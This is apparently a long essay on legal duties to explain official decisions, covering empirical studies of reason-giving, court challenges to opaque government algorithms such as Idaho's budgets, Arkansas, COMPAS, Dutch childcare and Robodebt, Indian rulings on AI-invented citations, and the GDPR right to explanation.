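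The main comparison covered 2,461 new contracts signed between January 2007 and September 2015. In the 2021 working paper, the simplest calculation showed a 25-point rise in competition, but the estimate was uncertain enough to make the result borderline. When Stiglitz accounted for differences between years and between agencies, the estimate rose to 35 points and became more precise. Adding details about the firms and the place of work lowered it to 31 points.

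He also compared contracts just above $20 million with contracts just below, and found a gap of about 50 points that had not existed before the reform. This method is reliable only if nobody adjusts a contract's value to stay under the line. An official who trims a deal to $19.9 million to avoid writing a justification moves an uncompeted contract from above the line to below it, which exaggerates the gap. Stiglitz's formal test in the working paper detected no significant trimming after the reform, but in the article published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2025, he found that sophisticated parties did sort themselves around the threshold.

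The 50-point figure is therefore probably too high. The estimates of 31 to 35 points are safer, since they barely changed when Stiglitz left out every contract within $1 million of the line, and the 2025 article still describes the increase in competition as substantial. The sorting is also evidence that the duty matters, because nobody would bother to avoid a duty that made no difference.

Government auditors saw the same pattern. In *Federal Contracting* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, complained of a slow start to the new justifications. GAO later found that the number of 8(a) contracts above $20 million that the Defense Department awarded without competition began to drop below 20 in 2011 (Clemens, *GAO Reports Decline in DoD's $20M+ Sole-Source Contracts to Small Biz*, 2016). Some agency officials attributed the decline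 at least partly to the new rule, and high-value competed 8(a) awards rose, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2016).

Two features of the rule make it harder to apply the result to a refusal letter. The rule also required publication and a second official's approval, so the study cannot show what writing reasons alone would have done. And it applied only to officials who skipped competition, so some may have invited bids to avoid the paperwork rather than because they had reconsidered the deal. Similarly, the American statute that requires a brief explanation when an agency denies an application requires none when the agency grants it. If the procurement result carries over, such a duty will push officials towards granting applications, including some from people who do not qualify.

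The reform also had drawbacks. Stiglitz's working paper implies that the number of large 8(a) contracts fell by more than half relative to small ones. He could not tell whether agencies had dropped favours they could not defend in public or worthwhile purchases. The share of large awards going to tribal firms fell by about 35 percentage points relative to small awards, and the share going to firms with addresses in or near Washington rose by 21, although no more of the work took place there. Stiglitz suspects that Washington firms had easier access to lawyers who knew how to handle a justification. That is plausible, but the Washington increase appears only after he adjusts for year and agency, and the tribal decrease has another possible explanation. Before the reform, agencies could give tribal firms contracts of any size without competition, so those firms may have held more of the contracts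 that were hard to justify.

Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found similar side effects at a different threshold in federal purchasing, above which contracts face more rules and oversight. Contracts bunched at the threshold, the extra scrutiny discouraged some purchases, and the contracts that received more scrutiny turned out worse. Carril studied the whole package of controls, of which written reasons are only a part, but the results are still a reason not to assume that more paperwork leads to better decisions.

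### Judges who wrote before they decided

The procurement data show what officials did, but not whether they thought harder. John Zhuang Liu, a legal scholar, examined this more directly in experiments on serving Chinese judges. An early version of this work appears in Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016).

The 145 judges, who were attending training classes in Hangzhou, read about a woman whom three men had robbed in her car. She chased their motorcycle to get her wallet back and hit it, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter, and how long to imprison her if she was guilty. Half of them also read that she was a government official, that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited the same day, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribery.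 The bribe had no legal bearing on self-defence, but it gave the judges a reason to dislike her.

Liu then varied the procedure. Some judges decided straight away, some had to write brief reasons first, and some had to wait one minute before they could enter a decision. The average sentences, in years, were:

| Procedure | Judges told of the bribe | Judges not told | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 2.04 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
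| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Among judges who decided immediately, knowing about the bribe nearly tripled the sentence. Writing reasons before deciding reduced that difference by about three-quarters, and waiting before deciding reduced it by about as much.

These numbers are shaky because each group had only about two dozen judges. The reduction in the gap after writing was only marginally significant, and the reduction after waiting narrowly missed even that threshold. The procedures had no clear effect on how many judges convicted her. The published article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), reports the same pattern more confidently. It says that judges who wrote first were significantly less affected by the irrelevant fact, and that a forced pause had a similar effect.

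A second case in the dissertation tested whether writing made judges less responsive to everything. A poor man whose employer had not paid him for three months stole cash from his co-workers. Some judges also learned that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which Chinese law requires them to count against him. These judges gave him sentences roughly a year longer under all three procedures. Writing and waiting seem to have reduced the influence of a fact the judges should have ignored without stopping them from using one they were supposed to consider.

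The judges also rated their confidence. In the bribe case, those who decided at once averaged 72 per cent, against 64 per cent for those who wrote first. Liu takes this as a sign that writing made them question their first reaction, much as American judges say happens when an opinion "will not write". In the theft case, where the first reaction agreed with the law, confidence did not fall.

If waiting a minute works as well as writing, much of the benefit may come from slowing down, and an agency could get that benefit without sending anyone a letter. The woman with the back condition would then get a more careful decision but nothing to contest it with. Timing also matters, because Liu's judges wrote before deciding, whereas many officials decide first and write the letter afterwards.

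Another experiment in the dissertation tested that difference in timing among judges. In the case they decided, a poor man rushing his wife, who was in labour, to hospital by motorcycle hit someone, who then spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay for the victim's lost income, which he could not easily afford. Judges who gave their verdict before their reasons ordered him to pay 138,402 yuan on average, while those who wrote their reasons first ordered 183,490. Liu considers the higher figure better because it is closer to the legally required amount. A reader who thinks judges should show mercy in such a case could see the increase as a drawback of making them write reasons first.

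In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, the legal scholars Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir (2025) designed four experiments around "hard cases", in which following the rule would produce an unfair result, and registered their plans before collecting data. They tested whether having to give reasons changes people's willingness to depart from the rule, and whether it changes how far one departure spreads to later, easier cases. A follow-up, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, with three language models that newer ones have since replaced. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, in contrast to the humans'. The models rigidly followed their instructions, whether these were to follow the law or to do justice.

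### When someone else writes the reasons

Many judges decide cases but have a law clerk draft the opinion. Liu's 2018 article includes an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of reasons in this way. Delegation strengthened the influence of an irrelevant fact on their decisions.

One likely explanation is that a judge who delegates the writing loses the chance to discover that the argument does not work. He may also feel freer to follow his first reaction, because he expects a competent writer to find support for it. Liu's other results fit this explanation, since judges who had to spend time with the case before committing to a decision did better.

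An official who decides a claim and then has a language model write the refusal letter has delegated in the same way. Liu studied judges and human drafting, so the result does not prove that software would have the same effect, but the features that plausibly caused the harm are present here too. A clerk who cannot find a respectable argument may tell the judge, and that safeguard may be missing with software, which will generally produce a letter unless the agency has also set it up to flag weak cases.

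A competent drafter can almost always find reasons to justify a decision. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran further experiments with serving Chinese judges and confirmed that facts outside the law could sway them. They then looked at how the judges justified their decisions. The judges stretched or narrowed legal concepts and standards, and manipulated the question of whether a law applied. They also found or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. An official who dislikes a benefit claimant can do the same, for example by reading "stand" to include leaning on a table, or by deciding that an examination two years ago is too old to count.

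Judges in the United States also left real influences on their decisions out of their opinions. For *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but judges were more likely to convict when the defendant showed no sympathy for his victim. Yet, as Liu's dissertation recounts, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent, law and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Because the judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict they could not revise, the experiment does not show whether writing first would have improved their decisions.

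Reasons can also leave out an influence that nobody would think improper. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most say in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. But when Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) watched judges work through a case, they typically read earlier decisions first and spent longer on those than on the statutes. Precedent seems to have influenced their rulings significantly, but they rarely mentioned it in their reasons. Someone contesting such a judgment would attack its reading of the statute without knowing that an earlier case had influenced the ruling.

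### Biases that survive an explanation

A dislike of one defendant is a fairly crude bias, and a judge who stops to think may recognise it. Political loyalty is harder to notice. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tested reason-giving on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who judged proposed policies. They compared it with cost-benefit analysis, in which people must put numbers on the gains and losses of a policy, and looked at three biases:

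- partisan reasoning, meaning that people favour a policy because their own party proposed it;
- framing, meaning that people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains;
- scope insensitivity, meaning that people pay too little attention to how large the benefits and costs are.

Having to give reasons did almost nothing to reduce partisan reasoning. Cost-benefit analysis significantly reduced people's support for their own side's policies, and trying to do the analysis seems to have mattered more than doing it correctly. Giving reasons worked better against scope insensitivity, where it produced the only statistically clear improvement. Cost-benefit analysis looked somewhat more effective against framing, but it did relatively little unless people also gave reasons. No procedure eliminated framing effects or partisanship.

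Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure reduces a bias only if it disrupts the mental process behind it. Having to give reasons may interrupt a quick emotional reaction. It helps less when the bias has already shaped how a person reads the evidence, because the reasons they write will then seem honest and well supported to them. On this account, an official who believes that most back pain is exaggerated could explain a hundred refusals without noticing that belief. The participants were ordinary citizens doing simplified tasks, whereas real officials have training, colleagues and lawyers. But training does not obviously protect against partisanship. U.S. Supreme Court justices write longer reasons than almost anyone, and their votes still suggest partisanship.

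### What an appeals board saved by not explaining

Agencies object to giving reasons mainly because it takes time. Liu's experiments give a rough idea of how much. In the bribe case, judges who decided at once took 206 seconds on average, and those who wrote brief reasons took 322. In the simpler theft case, writing reasons almost tripled the time, from 81 seconds to 239, and barely changed the sentences judges imposed. If officials must give reasons in every case, they will therefore spend much of the extra time on cases they would have decided correctly anyway. Nobody can reliably identify those cases in advance, because an official who has made a biased decision may also think the case was easy.

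The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews American immigration judges' rulings on deportation and asylum. In August 2002, as Stiglitz notes, the Justice Department adopted "streamlining" rules that allowed the Board to affirm a ruling without giving substantial reasons. A single member could uphold the result in a two-sentence order, without endorsing everything the immigration judge had written. The government wanted to clear a backlog of tens of thousands of cases.

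The Board got faster, but it also ruled for immigrants much less often. A 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association found that immigrants won about one appeal in four before the reform and about one in ten after it. People challenged about 5 per cent of the Board's decisions in the federal courts before the reform, and about 25 per cent within a few years. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner reported that his court had wholly or partly reversed the Board in 40 per cent of the 136 petitions it had decided on the merits over the past year, compared with 18 per cent of other civil cases in which the government was defending an earlier win. He wrote that the handling of these cases "has fallen below the minimum standards of legal justice."

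This cannot all be blamed on the missing reasons. The government also cut the Board from 23 members to 11, gave most appeals to one member instead of three, and set deadlines. Some immigrants may have gone to court mainly to delay deportation. Stiglitz prefers the procurement rule as a test because it separates decisions with a duty to give reasons from those without one much more cleanly. The Board's experience is better evidence about workload. When the Board stopped explaining its decisions, much of the work of finding out whether a ruling was sound moved to the federal appeals courts, whose judges had only the immigration judge's opinion to work from.

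Agencies that write rules make a similar complaint about delay. Chen and Libgober report that scholars still disagree about whether demands for explanation have "ossified" American rulemaking or whether the problem is more theoretical than real. The fall in large contracts that Stiglitz reports somewhat supports the first view, though signing a contract is a much smaller task than writing a regulation.

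To avoid the burden of giving reasons that the parties do not want, Zamir proposes in *With no reason* that litigants in civil disputes could agree, with the court's approval, to accept a ruling without them. That may suit two companies that want a quick answer. It would be riskier between a claimant and an agency, because the agency could offer a faster decision to people who cannot wait, and those people would give up their means of contesting it before knowing they had lost.

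An official can meet a duty to give reasons, at least on paper, by pasting in a standard paragraph, which takes a few seconds and needs nobody's consent. The judges in Liu's study had to write their own reasons, and much of the benefit seems to have come from the pause this required. There is little cause to expect the same benefit from pasting.

### Who reads the reasons

Psychologists have studied for decades how people behave when they expect to explain themselves. In the best-known review, published in 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under specific conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to account for it, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear. The audience must have a legitimate reason to ask, be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy, and be interested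 in how people decided rather than what they decided. People who know the audience's view tend to shift towards it, and people who learn of the audience only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done. A wider review by Aleksovska and colleagues in 2019, covering five decades of experiments, also found that the effects depend on the form of accountability.

A hostile recipient meets only some of these conditions. She knows her own case better than the official does, and she will look closely at how he decided it because she wants a different result, and he knows it. He may give in if he fears her appeal, or write his reasons defensively if he has already decided. But she can bring the decision before a tribunal or court, which is a better audience because it has no stake in the outcome and the official cannot be sure what it will think.

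Readers with no power over a decision may have little effect on it. In one of Liu's experiments, some judges learned that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning anonymously in a writing class. This made no detectable difference to their rulings. The experiment had only about 50 judges, so it could have missed a modest effect. An anonymous class discussion also probably gave the judges little to worry about.

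Most people who lose never challenge the decision. In *Mathews*, the reversal rate was much higher for appealed disability decisions than for all decisions, which is possible only if most people dropped out along the way. Some of them had no case, but others may have been too ill or discouraged to go on, and no one checked the officials who decided their cases.

An agency can check its own decisions for errors. For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits for former members of the American armed forces, sent a random 5 per cent or so of its judges' draft opinions to a team of staff lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. Because the selection was random, Ho and colleagues could treat it as an experiment in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), using records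 of nearly 600,000 cases. They found that reviewed decisions were no less likely than others to be appealed or reversed. Internal records suggested that this was because the Board used the programme to report how accurate its judges were, and every error the reviewers flagged lowered the score. The reviewers had the files and the expertise, but they worked for an organisation that looked better when they found nothing, whereas a claimant who has lost has an incentive to find errors.

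Stiglitz tested most directly whether checking matters in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, using laboratory experiments in which people could abuse a position of trust for their own benefit. Having to give reasons powerfully deterred abuse, but mainly when someone would review whether the reasons were reasonable, as a court does. This fits the procurement study, where a second official had to approve each justification. Unreviewed reasons can still help, since Liu's judges improved without any threat of reversal, but their improvement depended on writing before they decided. Neither condition is met when an official decides first, has someone else write the letter and expects no appeal.

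## What have courts done when a public body could not explain its algorithm?

Since about 2011, people in several countries have gone to court over public decisions that officials could not explain because software had produced or shaped them. Some of that software was little more than a spreadsheet, but the cases still bear on AI because judges had to work out what an agency owes a person when nobody there knows why it decided her case as it did.

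### Idaho's home-care budgets

Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people live at home. In Idaho, an assessor visits each adult with a developmental disability every year and fills in a six-page form, and software converts the answers into a budget. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho explained that the software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements. Courthouse News reported that the starting sum had once been $54,965.

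In July 2011 the state sent out notices of lower budgets. Some people lost as much as 42 per cent, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The notice included copies of the form and the calculation but did not explain why the budget had gone down. The state also refused to release its formula, which it called a trade secret, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the claimants.

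They sued in January 2012. Winmill stopped the cuts and later rejected three versions of the notice. In the third, an assessor could tick a box to confirm that she had "observed or verified" a change, such as a man now being able to dress himself. Winmill objected that an assessor relying on someone else's word could tick that box and write nothing more, so the man would not know whom to contradict. He suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a blank line for the explanation.

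The lawsuit also exposed how the state had built the tool. Analysts could use only 733 of the 3,512 records of past claimants they started with, because the rest had missing data, unmatched identity numbers or impossible entries, such as a budget of $24 million. State employees estimated that the tool would give 10 to 15 per cent of people too little, but the state had never counted them. Officials had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered by hand before the state abolished that review.

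Claimants were left with an appeal that few of them could use. To get a higher budget, they had to show a risk to "health and safety", a phrase the state had not defined. The assessor's scores came from a copyrighted test booklet that claimants could look at but not bring to the hearing. Some 859 people had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that these people's appeals got filed, a programme manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

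Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in breach of due process. He ordered the state to improve and test it, define its standard, open the booklet to challenge, and find every claimant a competent helper before confirming a cut. In requiring helpers, he went further than most rulings on reasons do, recognising that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot read it.

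The state agreed in a settlement to replace the tool and to let people keep their older budgets until then if those were higher. A working group that included the claimants' own lawyers helped to choose a commercial assessment. Its publisher would not let claimants see the manual, and apparently nobody had asked whether it would. After a judge ruled in 2023 that the state could not withhold the manual from claimants throughout the process, the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), Winmill accepted that the state had chosen the assessment reasonably but found it in contempt, mainly because it had delayed the launch without asking him for more time. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), a paper for legislators, described the department as back at "square one"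 that January, nearly fifteen years after the cuts.

### Arkansas and the algorithm nobody could explain

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. From January 2016, a nurse still asked the person more than 280 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to sort them into one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours. The state had a respectable reason for the change. Federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

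The department's own check in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours, according to *ARChoices*, a handout by the claimants' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas. People received an 18-page report of their assessment, but the handout reports that the head of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no one in the department who could explain it. The department had also lost the data it had used to set the hours. At a federal trial in 2016, its software and the founder of the classification system produced different results for the same client, so even a perfect account of the published method might not have explained her hours. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes an amputee whose care the system reduced because he had no "foot problems".

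The claimants won that federal case, but their victory fixed only some of the problems, and seven of them sued again in state court in January 2017. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average. The trial judge barred the department from reducing their care while the case went on, and the state's supreme court agreed that they were likely to win (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017)).

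In May 2018 the judge banned the algorithm for everyone until the department properly adopted a rule governing its use, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. The win was narrow, because an agency can fix a defect in rule-making by following the right procedure and still be unable to explain a single result. Arkansas tried to fix the defect almost at once with an emergency rule. The judge held the state in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that finding in 2019.

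The state could not simply go back to relying on nurses' judgment, because federal officials told it they would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*). In 2019 it brought in a different system, which found 30 per cent of the people in the programme ineligible for any care (*Medicaid Home-Based Care*). Three people who appealed immediately and asked to keep their care during the appeal still lost it for months. The state settled with them for $460,000 (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

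### Houston's teachers and a vendor's secret

Arkansas officials did not understand their system, and Houston's school district could not have checked its own because the method belonged to the software firm SAS. The district used SAS's statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, compared with the progress of pupils across Texas. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. They saw their scores and a general description of the method, but SAS kept the code and detailed calculations secret.

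The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. Their expert got far more access to the code than any teacher would have, but still could not reproduce the scores. Judge Stephen Smith noted in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) that the district did not verify the scores either. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

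Smith rejected the argument that the scores were too irrational to use. But he let the due process claim go to trial, because a teacher who cannot check a score cannot show that it is wrong. He reasoned that if SAS's secrecy is incompatible with due process, the district has to give up the policy, but SAS can keep its code as a trade secret. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

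### Why Loomis lost in Wisconsin

In a Wisconsin criminal case, Eric Loomis also faced a score calculated by a secret method. Prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. It rated Loomis a high risk on every scale. The judge mentioned the rating in court and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis saw his scores, but the company would not disclose how it weighted his answers.

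In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he could not test the accuracy of a risk score used in sentencing him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence, for two main reasons. He could check and correct the inputs, which were his own answers and his public criminal record. The score also had not decided the sentence, because the trial judge had other grounds and said that he would have imposed the same term without it. The court did require future reports to warn in writing that, among other things, the method is secret and some studies had found it might rate minority defendants as riskier than they are.

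The first reason is weak. Houston's teachers could also have checked their pupils' test results, but that would not have told them whether the model had used those results correctly. The second reason explains the outcome better. The Houston district wanted to dismiss teachers because of the score, while the Wisconsin judge could point to reasons of his own. But this distinction depends heavily on a judge's report of what influenced him. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, federal judges never mentioned the personal details that had swayed them, which is a reason to doubt such reports. The Wisconsin court was also poorly informed. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that her colleagues did not understand the software and had refused to let its maker file a brief.

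An agency can learn the wrong lesson from *Loomis*, which is that it may never have to explain the score if it keeps an official in the process who can give some other reason for the decision.

### Dutch parents and the risk score

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out applications for childcare allowance that were likely to contain errors or fraud. The model gave an application a higher score if the applicant did not have Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how an official had to review each high-scoring application but was not told why the score was high.

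Parents learned that they had to repay their allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, and frequently could not find out what they had done wrong. Some who asked for their files got pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Parents objected and appealed, but for years they lost. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, read the law as requiring parents to repay the full amount even when they had failed to document only a small part of the cost. It abandoned that reading in October 2019.

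*Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. By then officials had wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

The model played only a limited part in this. The best-known group of parents, whose payments stopped in 2014, came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency, and the ruinous demands came from the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The unexplained score sent people into that process with an official who knew only that they were suspect and so could not give them a specific doubt to answer.

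### Robodebt

Australia's scheme had no opaque model in it at all. From 2015 the government looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26, and treated the result as her income in every fortnight of the year:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The formula assigned her A$1,000 of income for each fortnight of that period, so she appeared to owe money.

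The letters asked people to confirm or correct their income, but did not make clear that the department would otherwise assume they had earned it evenly across the year. One more sentence explaining this would have let most recipients see the mistake. The department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not fit the legislation.

Some claimants won challenges to their Robodebt debts before Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal from 2017. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions and the department did not appeal, so the department kept pursuing everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, the department cancelled her debt before a judge could rule. In a later case brought by Deanna Amato, the government consented in November 2019 to a declaration that her debt was unlawful. It had pursued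 about 433,000 people on the same basis. A class action brought refunds and A$112 million in compensation, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Secrecy did more harm than complexity

| Place | Main source of the failure | People affected | Time to a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bad data; a simple formula kept secret | About 4,000 in the programme | About a year to stop the cuts; no new tool after 14 |
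| Arkansas | A method officials did not understand; lost data | About 4,000 lost hours | 28 months to the ban |
| Houston | Vendor secrecy | Teachers across the district | Three years from lawsuit to settlement |
| Wisconsin | Vendor secrecy | Defendants with COMPAS reports | None |
| Netherlands | A harsh reading of the law; an unexplained risk score | More than 26,000 families | About six years for the best-known group |
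| Australia | A false assumption about income | About 433,000 | About four years to the ruling |

Only the Dutch model clearly learned its own patterns, and the law caused most of the harm in that case. In Idaho and Australia, a competent official could have explained the calculation on one page. Houston and Wisconsin had bought their systems on terms that prevented them from explaining how the systems worked. These cases suggest that agencies could have prevented much of the harm by disclosing what somebody already knew.

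However, this evidence includes only failures that people noticed. A woman whose care drops from 40 hours to 24 knows that something has changed, but a first-time applicant whom a machine-learning model ranks slightly too low has no earlier result to compare with her ranking, and she probably never calls a lawyer. Complex models may therefore do more harm than the court record suggests.

Few people sued, even when the harm was visible. About 100 people went to Legal Aid of Arkansas in a year when some 4,000 had lost hours of care, and seven brought the state case. In Idaho, sixteen people represented roughly 3,600. A union, a charity or a legal aid office supported all of these plaintiffs, as well as the teachers in Houston and Amato in Australia. The idea that people who lose out will check the algorithm therefore holds only where somebody else pays for the challenge. It also helps if a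 court can rule for everyone at once, since Australia's department lost one case after another without having to change anything.

### Reasons that cite cases no court decided

Indian courts have faced the opposite problem, in which officials gave full reasons but some of the content was invented. In October 2025 the Bombay High Court quashed an income tax assessment because the officer had relied on court decisions that did not exist. The judges told officials to cross-check what AI gives them (ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws* (2025)). The officer had cited three nonexistent decisions, and the tax demand was 279 million rupees, according to Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court*.

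A larger case, *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India* (2026), reached the Supreme Court of India a year later. A customs officer in Surat had fined Gadiya more than 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown ones, and the penalty had survived an appeal to the High Court of Gujarat. The Supreme Court judges looked up the officer's citations themselves. Some of the cases did not exist, and others did not support the points he cited them for. The court set the penalty aside without considering whether Gadiya had misdescribed the diamonds, and sent the matter to a different officer of the same rank.

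The Indian court applied a rule from one of its earlier rulings, that a decision resting on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not they affected the result. English courts require a challenger to show that inadequate reasons caused her real prejudice. The Indian rule will sometimes undo a correct decision, but the challenger does not have to prove what was in the officer's mind, which she could hardly ever do.

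The ruling soon helped another importer. On 11 August 2026 a customs commissioner in Mumbai made an order against Quanta Logistics. Joshi's *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* reports that the company's lawyers argued he had used AI without thinking for himself, and showed that two Supreme Court judgments he cited appeared in no database. The company had asked the customs department for copies on 1 September but received none. On 30 October the Bombay High Court quashed the order with the department's consent and gave the commissioner's office eight weeks from 5 November to decide again.

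The case establishes less than the headlines suggest because the department backed down. Kerry Thornhill observes in *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest*, Contestability's research note on the order, that the court did not record any admission that the department had used AI, or any check of the citations by the judges. The court also did not say whether the same person would decide again.

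Thornhill also points out that the company could find the flaw because Supreme Court judgments are public, so it could check them without any information from inside the department. An importer whose penalty rested on an unexplained risk score would have had to ask officials for the data behind it and hope they had kept it. And if the commissioner had cited two real judgments that software had picked and he had never read, searching the law reports would not have revealed this.

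## What are people now entitled to be told when a machine decides?

Idaho's claimants and Houston's teachers sued under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds only government. Several laws now give people a more specific right to information about automated or AI-assisted decisions, and many also bind banks, employers and other private firms. The laws differ most on whether the right still applies once a human has signed the decision.

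### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can demand that a human step in, and they can give their own view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on legislation, which must set its own safeguards.

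Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person subject to such a decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has a month to answer. Lawyers argued for years over whether this was a right to an explanation, partly because the GDPR mentions explaining the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding by itself.

When a rejected loan applicant asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated a credit score, SCHUFA relied on the word "solely", arguing that it only supplied the score and that lenders made the decisions. But a lender cannot explain a calculation it has never seen, so nobody would have given the applicant an explanation. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled against SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that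 producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

The ruling makes it harder for organisations to avoid article 22 by having a person sign off on a machine's decision. If officials at the disability agency nearly always followed the score, the woman with the back condition could argue that the score was the real decision. That argument would probably fail if the official had read her file and given the score only modest weight.

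The SCHUFA case left open how much an organisation must disclose. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. According to the judgment, the agency sent her a score that showed her credit standing to be very good, and explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

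An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK was entitled to more. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had told her nothing new. She went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
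- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

The CJEU instead held that the GDPR contains a "genuine right to an explanation", and that the right's main purpose is to let people contest automated decisions. The agency therefore had to explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

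The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, the agency might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent her contradicted the one that had lost her the contract.

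The Vienna court worried that a right to an explanation would be worthless if people could not check whether the explanation was true. Under the ruling, a false account breaches the GDPR because it does not describe what the agency "actually applied". But the judges did not give CK a right to see the formula or other people's scores, so she might still need a regulator or a court to check whether the agency had told her the truth.

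### What happens to the trade secret

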